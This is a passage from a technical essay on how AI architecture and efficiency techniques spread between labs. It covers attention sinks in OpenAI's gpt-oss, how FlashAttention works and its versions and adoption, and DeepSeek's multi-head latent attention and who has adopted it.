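If ten tokens each have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 10%. With s at 0, the ten weights total 33%, and with s at 2, about 6%. Training can therefore set how easily each head gives the text little weight. This is probably most useful in the layers with 128-token windows, where the start of a long text soon falls outside the window and can't absorb the surplus attention.

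A sink token is more flexible than OpenAI's s. Its key makes its score change with the query, and the head mixes its value into the output. OpenAI's s is the same for every query and adds nothing to the output. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a post from the group behind StreamingLLM, says OpenAI's design trades flexibility for simplicity and uses fewer parameters. The saving is negligible at this scale, since the larger gpt-oss model has 36 × 64 = 2,304 of these values and the vector for one extra token would hold 2,880 numbers. The practical benefit is that OpenAI doesn't have to insert a placeholder into every text.

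#### Whether OpenAI credited the idea

OpenAI wrote that the learned value in gpt-oss is "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", citing Miller for the first and Xiao and colleagues for the second. MIT HAN Lab wrote that the model card "explicitly attributes" the design to StreamingLLM.

The lab's wording is too strong. Calling two designs similar acknowledges earlier work, but a team could say the same about a design it had found independently. OpenAI's formula is also closer to Miller's, and the two are identical when s is 0. Elsewhere in its post, the lab describes the two designs as two paths to the same solution, which fits the evidence better.

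The case is good but incomplete when judged by the four conditions for adoption. Researchers had published both ideas well before gpt-oss came out, the citations show that OpenAI knew of them by then, and the released weights contain the learned values. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have had such a feature without the publications. Other researchers had noticed the underlying behaviour earlier. For example, a 2019 study found that the language model BERT put much of its attention on punctuation and separators. OpenAI could have seen the same behaviour in its own models.

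Software companies adopted StreamingLLM itself much sooner. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added it to a software library in October 2023, Hugging Face in December and Nvidia in January 2024. They only had to change how a program manages its cache, whereas OpenAI had to add its variant during training.

### Whether OpenAI held its best techniques back

A sceptic could object that gpt-oss is a poor guide to OpenAI's closed models, because the company may have built it from public parts so that rivals would learn nothing. People raised this possibility within days of the release. Newsletter writer thezvi's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes Dimitri von Rütte calling gpt-oss "probably the most standard MoE [mixture-of-experts] transformer that ever was". David Holz, the head of the image-generation company Midjourney, asked whether OpenAI had made the model simple on purpose.

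OpenAI could have kept a private technique out of gpt-oss at little expense. By thezvi's figures, the computing for the larger model's training run cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. If leaving the technique out had raised that by a quarter, OpenAI would have paid about $1 million to $2 million more.

OpenAI did withhold details of the data and training. The card describes the pretraining data as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, but doesn't give the mixture. It describes the reinforcement learning as similar to that used for o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, but gives no recipe. Raschka and thezvi both suspect that the important differences between labs lie more in data and training methods than in architecture. If they are right, OpenAI could publish its real architecture and still protect most of what it valued.

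Some evidence suggests that gpt-oss was not a deliberate decoy. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it trained the models using "our most advanced pre-training and post-training techniques". This is marketing, and it could be true of the training methods even if the architecture was ordinary, but it would be an awkward claim to make about a model stripped of the company's best work. The design also has oddities that a standard template would lack. Raschka found bias terms in the attention layers, which are small learned additions that most developers consider redundant and that Raschka had not seen in use since GPT-2. The 128-token window is also unusually short. These details look more like habits from OpenAI's own code than parts chosen to be uninformative.

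The release also carried some risk to OpenAI's secrets. The models show their full reasoning, and thezvi called the release a huge mistake partly because rivals could train on that reasoning and work back towards OpenAI's methods.

gpt-oss is probably better evidence about some components of OpenAI's closed models than about others. OpenAI quite likely trained closed models with PyTorch, Triton and FlashAttention too, because a company would have little reason to maintain separate training software for one open release. gpt-oss is weaker evidence about architecture, because a lab can easily leave a private technique out of an open model, and will do so if it wants to protect it. The share of public parts is therefore probably higher in gpt-oss than in OpenAI's best models.

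### Disclosures by Google and xAI

Google's Gemma models also give a partial view of a lab whose strongest models are closed. Gemma 2, from 2024, also alternates full attention with windowed attention, using windows of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for each full-attention layer and uses windows of 1,024 tokens. Google's reports on these models are more useful to other developers than OpenAI's model card because they include controlled comparisons. Raschka cites one finding that windowed attention barely affects performance. In another comparison, between models with 9 billion weights, a wide network averaged 52.0 on four tests and a deeper one averaged 50.8.

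Raschka found in the GPT-3 paper that OpenAI was already using the alternating layers in 2020. Someone who compared only the released models might instead conclude that OpenAI had copied them from Gemma 2.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 with code to run the model. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion weights. It uses rotary position embeddings, and its 48 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. Three of its main components are therefore also in gpt-oss, and none of the three came from xAI or OpenAI. The code alone leaves open how xAI came to choose them.

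### Two counts of where techniques come from

Barnett's catalogue lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those the two models inherited from their predecessors. Barnett classifies 7 of them as academic and 29 as industrial.

Universities produced two of the four innovations in data and tokenization and two of the seven that make each training step more efficient, including FlashAttention, but only one of the nine methods for spreading training across many GPUs and one of the eight changes to architecture. Many of the industrial innovations came from companies that are now closed labs or keep their strongest models closed. OpenAI, for example, published a way of training models to fill in missing text. Open labs have borrowed a good deal from these companies, which now publish less.

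The split between 7 and 29 is rough. Every entry counts once, whether it changed the whole field or saved a little memory. Developers tend to cite their own work, and Barnett points out that DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for V3. Each entry also gets a single label, even if a mixed team produced it. The paper on attention sinks had authors from two universities and two companies, and its first author did part of the work as an intern at Meta. The count can also omit informal sources. Miller's proposal was a blog post, and Xiao and colleagues cite a Reddit post among the work on extending models to longer texts.

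*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) recorded which known innovations were used in each of the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Innovations from Google, excluding DeepMind, which was then a separate laboratory, appeared 55 times across the ten models. OpenAI's appeared 19 times and Meta's 13.

Those figures can't be used to compare companies with universities, because Cottier and colleagues left purely academic innovations out of their results. Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights during training, is missing for that reason. They also warn that some of their choices were arbitrary. OpenAI and Meta would change places if the researchers dropped one innovation, the use of examples in a prompt to show a model what to do.

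Even the origin of a well-known technique can be uncertain. Cottier and colleagues credit pre-normalization, which rescales the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after it, to a 2019 paper by Baevski and Auli, while OpenAI's card cites GPT-2 and a 2020 paper. The card's references also differ between versions, with one citing two more mixture-of-experts papers than the version on OpenAI's website.

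Both studies measure who published the techniques that are publicly known, so neither count can include private innovations. Barnett started from models that their developers had described in detail and looked up the paper behind each technique, but a secret technique has no such paper. Cottier and colleagues needed written evidence that a model used an innovation, so they excluded GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, about which too little was public. Both counts would therefore be the same however many of GPT-4's techniques were private.

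## FlashAttention: how it works and how it spread

FlashAttention gives the same result as ordinary attention but moves far less data between a GPU's main memory and its on-chip memory. Dao, Fu and colleagues described the method in *FlashAttention* (2022) and released their code.

### Why ordinary attention is slow

For a text of N tokens, each attention head computes N × N scores. A standard implementation multiplies the queries by the keys and writes all the scores to main memory. It then reads them back, turns them into softmax weights and writes those to main memory too. Finally, it reads the weights back and uses them to compute weighted sums of the values.

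At 8,192 tokens, each head has about 67 million scores. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they take up 134 megabytes per head, or 8.6 gigabytes for the 64 heads of one layer. The program writes and reads the scores once each and does the same with the weights, so it moves 8.6 gigabytes four times, or 34 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100, the chip used in most of the early tests, moves at most 2 terabytes per second to and from main memory, so the transfers take about 17 milliseconds. With vectors of 128 numbers per head, the multiplications would take only about 7 milliseconds at the chip's top speed.

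The A100's on-chip memory is roughly ten times as fast as its main memory, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it. The total, about 20 megabytes, is too small to hold one attention head's scores.

Before 2022, many researchers tried to speed up attention by approximating it, for example by skipping some of the scores. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these methods reduced the arithmetic but ran no faster, because their designers had largely overlooked memory transfers.

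### The algorithm step by step

FlashAttention never stores the full table of scores. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks, or tiles, that fit in on-chip memory, and runs the whole calculation as one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU). In the order that later versions use, the kernel does the following:

1. It loads one block of queries.
2. It loads one block of keys and values and computes the scores for that pair of blocks.
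3. For each query, it updates three running quantities: the largest score so far, the sum of the exponentials, and the total of the values weighted by those exponentials.
4. It discards the scores and repeats steps 2 and 3 with the next block of keys and values.
5. After the last block, it divides the total by the sum and writes the result to main memory.

Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the sum over the whole row of scores. Programs also subtract the row's largest score before taking exponentials, since e⁸⁹ is already too large for the usual 32-bit format. A kernel that has processed only one block has neither the final sum nor the final maximum, so it uses the maximum so far and corrects the earlier results whenever it finds a larger score.

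Let m be the running maximum, ℓ the running sum and o the running total. For a new block with scores x and values v, the updates are

m′ = max(m, largest x)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(x − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(x − m′) v

The factor e^(m − m′) converts the old results to the new maximum. If the maximum hasn't changed, the factor is 1.

Suppose a query has scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3, and the matching values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The kernel processes the scores in blocks of two. The second block raises the maximum from 2 to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old results by e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

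| | Scores 1 and 2 | Scores 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 2 | 4 |
| Earlier sum, rescaled | none | 1.368 × 0.135 = 0.185 |
| Added to the sum | e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 1.368 | e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.368 |
| Running sum | 1.368 | 1.553 |
| Earlier total, rescaled | none | 23.68 × 0.135 = 3.20 |
| Added to the total | 10 × 0.368 + 20 × 1 = 23.68 | 30 × 1 + 40 × 0.368 = 44.72 |
| Running total | 23.68 | 47.92 |

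The result is 47.92 / 1.553 = 30.86. Ordinary softmax gives the four scores weights of 3.2%, 8.7%, 64.4% and 23.7%, and the weighted average of the values is also 30.86.

In training, the forward pass computes the model's predictions, then a backward pass works out how each model parameter should change. The backward pass needs the attention weights again, so ordinary programs keep them in main memory. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the softmax statistics for each query, and recomputes the scores block by block. In later versions, the statistics for each query are a single number, L = m + log ℓ, and the kernel recovers the attention weight for any score x as e^(x − L).

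Dao and colleagues measured the forward and backward passes of attention in a medium-sized GPT-2 model on an A100. Because of the recomputing, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard method (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion), but it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

### How the memory traffic grows

Let N be the sequence length, d the length of a head's vectors, and M the number of values that fit in on-chip memory. Dao and colleagues proved that when M is between d and Nd, standard attention needs on the order of Nd + N² accesses to main memory, and FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d²/M.

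FlashAttention's bound on memory traffic follows from counting blocks. In the 2022 version, each block of keys and values roughly fills the on-chip memory, so there are about Nd/M blocks. The kernel reads all the queries, which contain Nd numbers, once per block, for a total of about N²d²/M.

For long texts, FlashAttention's traffic is therefore about d²/M times that of standard attention. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio is roughly a twelfth when d is 64 and a third when d is 128, given 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which holds about 50,000 two-byte numbers. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this rate of growth for every size of on-chip memory in the range.

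The extra memory FlashAttention needs grows only in proportion to N. The arithmetic still grows with N², and FlashAttention doesn't shrink the KV cache.

### What the first experiments found

Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with code already in use. For BERT-large, an older language model, they started from the Nvidia implementation that had set the training record in MLPerf 1.1, a round of standard speed tests. On eight A100 GPUs, Nvidia's code took an average of 20.0 minutes to reach the target accuracy, and FlashAttention took 17.4.

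The gains were larger for GPT-2. The small version took 9.5 days to train with Hugging Face's code, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. The medium version took 21.0, 11.5 and 6.9 days. Perplexity was practically the same with all three.

The size of the speedup depends on the baseline and the length of the text. Hugging Face's code was popular but not especially fast, so the 3.5-fold speedup for the small model overstates what an expert team would have gained. The 1.7-fold speedup over Megatron-LM is a fairer comparison for a large lab. Nvidia's BERT code was already well tuned, and its texts were only 512 tokens long, which limited how much time FlashAttention could save.

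Developers could also use the savings to process longer texts. With FlashAttention, a small GPT-2 with a context of 4,096 tokens took 3.6 days to train and reached a perplexity of 17.5 (lower is better). With Megatron-LM, a version with a context of 1,024 tokens took 4.7 days and reached 18.2.

The project used so little compute that a university group could pay for it. Barnett estimates that the paper's experiments took 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a six-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-R1.

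### Versions 2, 3 and 4

Later versions compute the same formula but make better use of newer chips. The table gives the speeds their developers measured for attention alone, as a share of the chip's theoretical maximum.

| Version | Published | Nvidia chip | Share of maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2022 | A100 | 25–40% |
| 2 | July 2023 | A100 | 50–73% |
| 3 | July 2024 | H100 | Up to 75% |
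| 4 | March 2026 | B200 | Up to 71% |

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) removed some arithmetic that GPUs do slowly. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second when it multiplies matrices but only 19.5 trillion in other calculations, so a small amount of rescaling can take a lot of time. Version 2 divides by the running sum once at the end, instead of after every block as the 2022 version did.

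Version 2 also spreads the work more evenly. The original assigned each head's work on each text to one processor, so a model with 64 heads processing a single long text would have left 44 of the A100's 108 processors idle. Version 2 divides each head's queries among several processors. In training tests on a model with 1.3 billion weights, it was 1.4 times as fast as a program without FlashAttention on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and 3.1 times as fast on texts of about 8,000.

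On the newer H100, version 2 reached only 35% of the chip's maximum speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reorganised the kernel so that some threads load data while others calculate, and so that the chip computes exponentials for one block while it multiplies matrices for another. This overlap saves time because the H100 can compute only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second, against 989 trillion operations in matrix multiplication. With vectors of 128 numbers, attention needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential, but the exponentials still take half as long as the multiplications. Version 3's forward pass was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2's.

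Nvidia's B200 made the imbalance worse, because its matrix units are more than twice as fast as the H100's but each of its processors computes exponentials no faster. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, which runs on other parts of the chip. It also rescales earlier results only when the maximum has risen enough to require correcting them by a factor of more than 256.

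In the worked example above, the correction was e² ≈ 7.4, so version 4 would skip it and keep subtracting the old maximum of 2. The sum would end at 11.475 and the total at 354.08, and dividing the total by the sum still gives 30.86.

FlashAttention version 4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and other engineers have already improved on it. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average speed gain of 7.3% over version 4 on the B200. When each token attends only to earlier ones, as in language models that generate text, the backward pass was 8.0% faster than in version 4, but the forward pass was 1.5% slower.

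### How it spread

FlashAttention reached industry within months. In June 2022, the fastest BERT training on rented cloud machines in MLPerf 2.0 used FlashAttention. That November, Microsoft and Dao's research group at Stanford submitted joint results for the next round (Affaticati, Doomra and colleagues, 2022, *Azure Collaborates with Hazy Research and NVIDIA to Achieve Unmatched MLPerf Results*). On the *Published Work* page, Affaticati credits FlashAttention by name and says the joint submission was the only one to train BERT in under two minutes on 16 virtual machines.

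Software libraries then made FlashAttention available to people who had never read the paper. By July 2023, engineers had added it to PyTorch and written versions for Triton and xFormers, a library of transformer components. Engineers also added it to other training libraries, including MosaicML's Composer and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX.

Dao wrote in July 2023 that FlashAttention had "seen wide adoption in large-scale training and inference". *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, repeats the claim, citing Dao, so it isn't independent evidence. Barnett's catalogue links FlashAttention to Meta's and DeepSeek's models, but it also counts techniques that developers cited as inspiration, so an entry doesn't prove that a particular model ran Dao's code.

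#### Evidence from closed labs

OpenAI made the clearest statement from a closed lab in its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss, where it wrote that both models "leverage the Flash Attention" algorithms to save memory and speed up training. That was 39 months after the paper came out, but OpenAI had probably been using the technique for much longer, since its public Triton repository contained a version of FlashAttention by July 2023.

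OpenAI also contributed to the technique, which a university group had published. Philippe Tillet, a researcher who worked on OpenAI's software, wrote the public version in that repository. Dao credits it as the first to put the blocks of queries in the outer loop and to divide the work along the length of the text. Dao built both ideas into version 2, which anyone could then use.

The evidence for Anthropic, Google and xAI in the papers and posts on FlashAttention is much weaker:

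- Anthropic had a version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens by July 2023, which Dao mentions as an example of growing demand for long texts. At that length, the scores for one head would fill 20 gigabytes. Anthropic almost certainly computed attention in pieces, but it could have done so with FlashAttention, a kernel of its own or some other method.
- Google researchers published a closely related algorithm before Dao and colleagues did. That makes it likely that Google had its own way of saving memory, and says little about whether it uses FlashAttention.
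- xAI gave computing support for version 4, according to its developers' blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*. A company that helps pay for a kernel probably hopes to use it, but the post doesn't say that xAI trained its models with it.

All three companies had a strong incentive to use FlashAttention or something similar, and I would expect that they do.

### An earlier paper from Google

Five months before FlashAttention, Rabe and Staats of Google Research showed how to compute exact attention without storing all the scores (*Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, 2021). Their method also splits the keys and queries into chunks, keeps track of maximums and sums, and recomputes scores in the backward pass. At 16,384 tokens, it cut the extra memory for a forward pass from 1 gigabyte to 17 megabytes.

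On TPUs, the chips Google designs for machine learning, Rabe and Staats's method was about 13% slower than standard attention in the forward pass at that length, and about 35% slower in training calculations. Dao and colleagues explain that Rabe and Staats reduced how much memory is in use at any one time, while FlashAttention reduces how much data the chip moves. Rabe and Staats say the reason is that standard attention already balances the TPU's arithmetic against its memory speed. Both explanations could be right, since the two groups used different chips as well as different programs.

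The main ideas in FlashAttention therefore came from several places:

| Idea | Source |
|---|---|
| Running maximum and sum for softmax | Milakov and Gimelshein, 2018 |
| Dividing by the softmax sum at the end of attention | Jang and colleagues, 2019 |
| Exact attention with little extra memory, including in training | Rabe and Staats, December 2021 |
| One GPU kernel that minimises memory traffic | Dao and colleagues, May 2022 |
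| Queries in the outer loop, work divided along the text | Tillet's Triton version, by July 2023 |

In *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) sped up softmax itself, with measured gains of up to 1.3 times. Dao and colleagues cite Rabe and Staats, thank them for discussing their algorithm, and call tiling and recomputation established techniques. Dao and colleagues' own contribution was to recognise that memory traffic was the main obstacle and to write a kernel that reduced it.

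Rabe and Staats's work is also a documented case of independent discovery. After they posted their first draft, someone told them that Jang and colleagues had already published the delayed division in 2019, so they added a note calling their equation a rediscovery. If they had worked at a secretive company and published nothing, an outsider who later saw the equation in the company's code might well have concluded that the company took it from the 2019 paper.

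This history makes it harder to judge the fourth condition for adoption, that the lab would not have been using the technique at that time without the publication. If Google now uses a memory-saving form of attention, it may not have got the basic algorithm from Stanford, though it could still have learned from Stanford's GPU kernel. It is harder to argue that OpenAI worked independently, because its model card names FlashAttention. But the Google paper was already public and Tillet could write fast kernels, so OpenAI would probably have had something similar before long anyway. The Stanford paper most likely saved it some months of work.

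### Why labs could adopt it quickly

A lab can check FlashAttention by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results, without training a model. When Rabe and Staats did this with their own method, the largest difference was 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. Barnett notes that mathematically equivalent methods can be validated without a large training run, using only a few forward and backward passes on enough hardware to test them at scale.

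An approximate method needs more testing than an exact one like FlashAttention, because it might make the model worse. On a set of long-text tasks, Dao and colleagues found that an approximate method called Linformer was 2.5 times as fast as a standard transformer, but its average score fell from 59.3 to 54.9. FlashAttention was 2.4 times as fast and scored 59.8. Another approximate method, linear attention, scored 59.6, so approximation doesn't always lower the score, but a lab has to check this for each model it plans to train.

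"Exact" here means exact apart from rounding. A computer can get slightly different last digits when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and version 4's fastest backward pass doesn't fix the order. A mode that fixes the order reaches 85–90% of the speed. The polynomial in version 4 is less accurate than the chip's exponential unit, but rounding to 16 bits afterwards hides nearly all the difference. Version 3's optional 8-bit mode, however, gives up precision for speed, so a careful lab would test its effect on training.

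Public code helped FlashAttention spread as much as its exactness did. Each version came with code, and versions 3 and 4 had permissive licences. Once a library includes the kernel, a lab can get most of the benefit by updating its software. Nvidia has built many of version 4's techniques into cuDNN, and version 4's developers say the latest cuDNN release performs about as well as their own code. A lab that uses cuDNN can therefore get much of the gain without installing FlashAttention.

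### New chips need new kernels

Unlike the mathematics, the code does not work on every chip. Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their kernels might not transfer between types of GPU, and that every new variant of attention would need its own kernel. The learned sink value in OpenAI's gpt-oss is one such variant. It only adds one term, e^(s − m), to the running softmax's sum before the final division, but someone still has to write that into the code.

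Even Nvidia's chips differ too much for one kernel to work on all of them. PyTorch's developers found that version 3 doesn't run on the B200 because it relies on matrix instructions that the chip no longer has. They have since made version 4 an option in FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that lets researchers define their own variants of attention, so fewer people should have to write kernels by hand. Labs that use Google's TPUs need different code, and Rabe and Staats's results suggest that they may gain less speed from it.

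These delays can give a closed lab a temporary advantage. Suppose attention took a fifth of a lab's training time, and in early 2024 its engineers privately wrote an H100 kernel twice as fast as version 2. Training would have taken 10% less time, so the lab could have done about 1.11 times as much training with the same compute. Version 3 would have given everyone else most of that gain in July 2024. The lab could then have tried to get ahead again on the next chip, but it would have been competing with Nvidia, which had a fast attention kernel for the B200's generation early on and supplies it to all its customers.

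## Multi-head latent attention: how it works and who uses it

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeek-V2 paper in May 2024, changes the model itself so that the KV cache takes up much less memory. FlashAttention, by contrast, speeds up attention without changing its result or shrinking the cache. To use multi-head latent attention, a lab has to train a new model with it or convert an old one, because updating a library isn't enough.

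The cache takes up the most memory in long conversations. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), a text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes of cache in Meta's Llama-3-70B, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes. Users of a server share the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs would have 500 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for 11 conversations of that length.

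A large cache also makes each new token slower to generate, because the GPUs have to read all of it. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so one chip would need about 13 milliseconds to read 42 gigabytes, and it would have little to calculate in that time. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) puts ordinary attention at about one operation per byte read, while the H100 can do about 295 in the time it takes to read one byte. A design that reads fewer bytes can therefore be faster even if it needs more arithmetic.

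### Multi-head, multi-query and grouped-query attention

The size of the cache depends on how many keys and values the model stores for each token, which depends in turn on how far its heads share them. Before DeepSeek-V2, developers had three main options:

- In multi-head attention, the original design, every head has its own key and value. A layer with 128 heads stores 128 keys and 128 values per token.
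- In multi-query attention, all the heads share one key and one value. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, proposed it in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) to reduce memory traffic.
- In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares a key and a value, so a layer with eight groups stores eight of each.

Multi-query attention saves the most memory but tends to make the model worse. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023), from Google Research, introduced grouped-query attention as a compromise. In the paper's experiments, it came close to multi-head attention in quality and was almost as fast as multi-query attention. Grouped-query attention became the usual choice for large open-weight models, including Llama-3-70B.

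### How latent attention compresses the cache

Latent attention gives every head its own keys and values but stores them in compressed form. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the equations. At each layer, a token arrives as a vector h of 7,168 numbers. The model multiplies it by a learned matrix D to get a much shorter vector c, called the latent, which has 512 numbers. Each head then has two more learned matrices, A and B, that turn the latent into that head's key and value:

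c = D h

k = A c

v = B c

The program caches only c. If it followed these equations literally, it would save memory but waste a great deal of time, since for every new token it would have to rebuild 128 keys and 128 values for each earlier token. It can avoid this by changing the order of the multiplications. For a query q,

q · (A c) = (Aᵀ q) · c

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The program multiplies the query by Aᵀ once and compares the result directly with every latent in the cache.

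For example, take a latent of (2, 1) and a matrix A with the rows (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3). The rebuilt key is (2, 5, 3), and a query of (1, 2, 1) gives a score of 2 + 10 + 3 = 15. Multiplying the query by Aᵀ instead gives (5, 5), and the dot product of that with the latent is also 10 + 5 = 15.

The values work in a similar way. If wⱼ is the attention weight of token j, then

Σ wⱼ (B cⱼ) = B (Σ wⱼ cⱼ)

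so the program can mix the latents first and apply B once at the end. Engineers can even do some of this work in advance. They merge Aᵀ into the matrix that produces the queries, and B into the output matrix that every attention layer applies to the results of its heads. The model then writes text without ever building a key or a value. Each latent does the job of both, so the chip reads it once and uses it twice.

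This folding is only worthwhile when the model generates text one token at a time. During training and when it first processes a prompt, the model computes the full keys and values and runs ordinary multi-head attention.

### Why position needs a separate key

Rotary position embeddings get in the way of the folding, because they rotate each query and key according to its token's position. For a query at position m and an earlier token at position n, the score would be

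q · (R_{n−m} A c) = (Aᵀ R_{m−n} q) · c

The rotation now sits between the query and A and depends on n, so the program would need a different folded query for every earlier token. At 100,000 tokens, it would need to prepare 100,000 folded queries for each head, which would eliminate the time saved.

DeepSeek's solution was to keep position out of the latent. The model makes one additional key of 64 numbers for each token, directly from h, and rotates only that. All the heads share it. Each head's query also gets 64 additional numbers to compare with it, and the model adds the two results:

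score = (q · A c + q′ · k′) / √(128 + 64)

Here q′ and k′ are the rotated parts, and 128 is the length of a head's ordinary key. The first product contains no rotation, so the folding works again. The cache stores the position key alongside the latent, for a total of 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer. When DeepSeek used YaRN to extend V3 to longer texts, it had to adjust only this small key.

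### The designs compared

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. The table shows how much cache it needs for a text of 131,072 tokens, at two bytes per number, and how much it would need with the other designs.

| Design | Stored per token in each layer | Numbers | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 128 keys and 128 values | 32,768 | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 8 keys and 8 values | 2,048 | 33 GB |
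| Latent | 1 latent and 1 position key | 576 | 9 GB |
| Multi-query | 1 key and 1 value | 256 | 4 GB |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives matching figures of 70 kilobytes of cache per token for V3, 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Qwen and Llama both use grouped-query attention with eight groups, and Llama needs more cache only because it has more layers.

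Latent attention shrinks the cache 3.6-fold compared with grouped-query attention with eight groups, the realistic alternative for large models in 2024. The reduction is 57-fold compared with multi-head attention, but few developers of large models would have chosen multi-head attention that year. Multi-query attention would have shrunk the cache more than latent attention does, so the case for latent attention depends on whether it makes a better model.

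### Quality and speed

DeepSeek's V3 report describes latent attention as comparable in quality to standard multi-head attention, and refers to V2 for the evidence. Most rivals, however, would be replacing grouped-query attention, and Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) pointed out in *TransMLA* that DeepSeek had published no experiment comparing latent attention with that design.

Other groups have since run that experiment, with mixed results. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao trained small models from scratch on the same data. With 1.47 billion weights, latent attention had a perplexity of 10.25 and grouped-query attention had 10.20, practically a tie.

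Zhipu AI at first got worse results with latent attention than with grouped-query attention. *GLM-5* (2026) compares a latent design that caches 576 numbers to a grouped-query design that caches 2,048. The latent design scored 48.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 33.5 on HumanEval, a coding test, while the grouped-query design scored 53.3 and 38.5.

The engineers traced the problem to their optimizer, Muon, which sets how far each weight moves at every training step. Muon evens out the changes within a matrix, and their recipe treated the matrices of all the heads as one. When they split these up so that each head could change at its own rate, the scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7. Zhipu says the repaired version matches grouped-query attention, but it was still slightly behind on these two tests and slightly ahead on a reading test.

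Zhipu's experience is probably informative about how such techniques spread. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, a more traditional optimizer, so it could not have warned anyone about Muon in its report. A lab that tried latent attention with Muon, saw a drop of five points and abandoned the technique would have made a reasonable decision on the evidence it had.

The cleanest measurements of speed come from converting existing models from grouped-query to latent attention, because the rest of the model stays the same. In *MLAfication*, Wang, Xie and Ji (2026) converted Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and served up to 5.35 times as many tokens per second as with the original. The gain depends on how far they compress the cache and how much of the work is attention, so a service that handles mostly short questions would gain less.

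### Who uses it

Several leading open-weight developers have used latent attention. Wang and colleagues list DeepSeek's models from V2 to V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3, and the GLM-5 series. Kimi K2 was out by July 2025, 14 months after the DeepSeek-V2 paper, and GLM-5 followed in February 2026.

There is strong evidence that Moonshot and Zhipu took the method from DeepSeek. Zhipu cites DeepSeek for it and uses the same 576 cached numbers, although the mathematics doesn't require that size. Moonshot's Kimi K2 matches DeepSeek-V3 even more closely. In *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), StepFun, another Chinese developer, calculated how much data several models have to read per token and got the same figure for K2 as for V3. That figure is what 61 layers of 576 numbers would produce, and two teams working independently are very unlikely to have chosen both the same number of layers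 and the same cache size. Moonshot did change something, since K2 needs only half as much attention arithmetic as V3.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the attention design of their strongest models, and none of them has confirmed using multi-head latent attention. Amodei has praised DeepSeek's handling of the KV cache, which shows that Anthropic knew about the method, but not that it used it.

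Cursor's Composer 2 is the closed product most likely to use latent attention, because its base model, Kimi K2.5, presumably has the same latent attention design as K2.

The best direct evidence about OpenAI, however, suggests that it did not switch to latent attention. Its gpt-oss models, released 15 months after the DeepSeek-V2 paper, use grouped-query attention. OpenAI may have had little to gain by switching. The larger gpt-oss model needs only about 4.8 gigabytes of cache at its maximum length. Storing 576 numbers per token in all 36 layers, as DeepSeek-V2 does in each of its own layers, would have taken 5.4 gigabytes. OpenAI could have used a smaller latent, since the heads in gpt-oss are half as long as DeepSeek's, or combined latents with short attention windows. But it had already made the cache small with grouping and short windows, which are older and simpler methods.

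This doesn't rule out latent attention in OpenAI's closed models, which are probably larger and handle longer texts, so they would benefit more.

### How well it suits a lab's chips

Latent attention reduces memory traffic but requires more arithmetic. After the folding, each head compares vectors of 576 numbers instead of 128. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that attention therefore takes about four times as much arithmetic as in a standard transformer, so arithmetic tends to replace memory as the limit for long texts.

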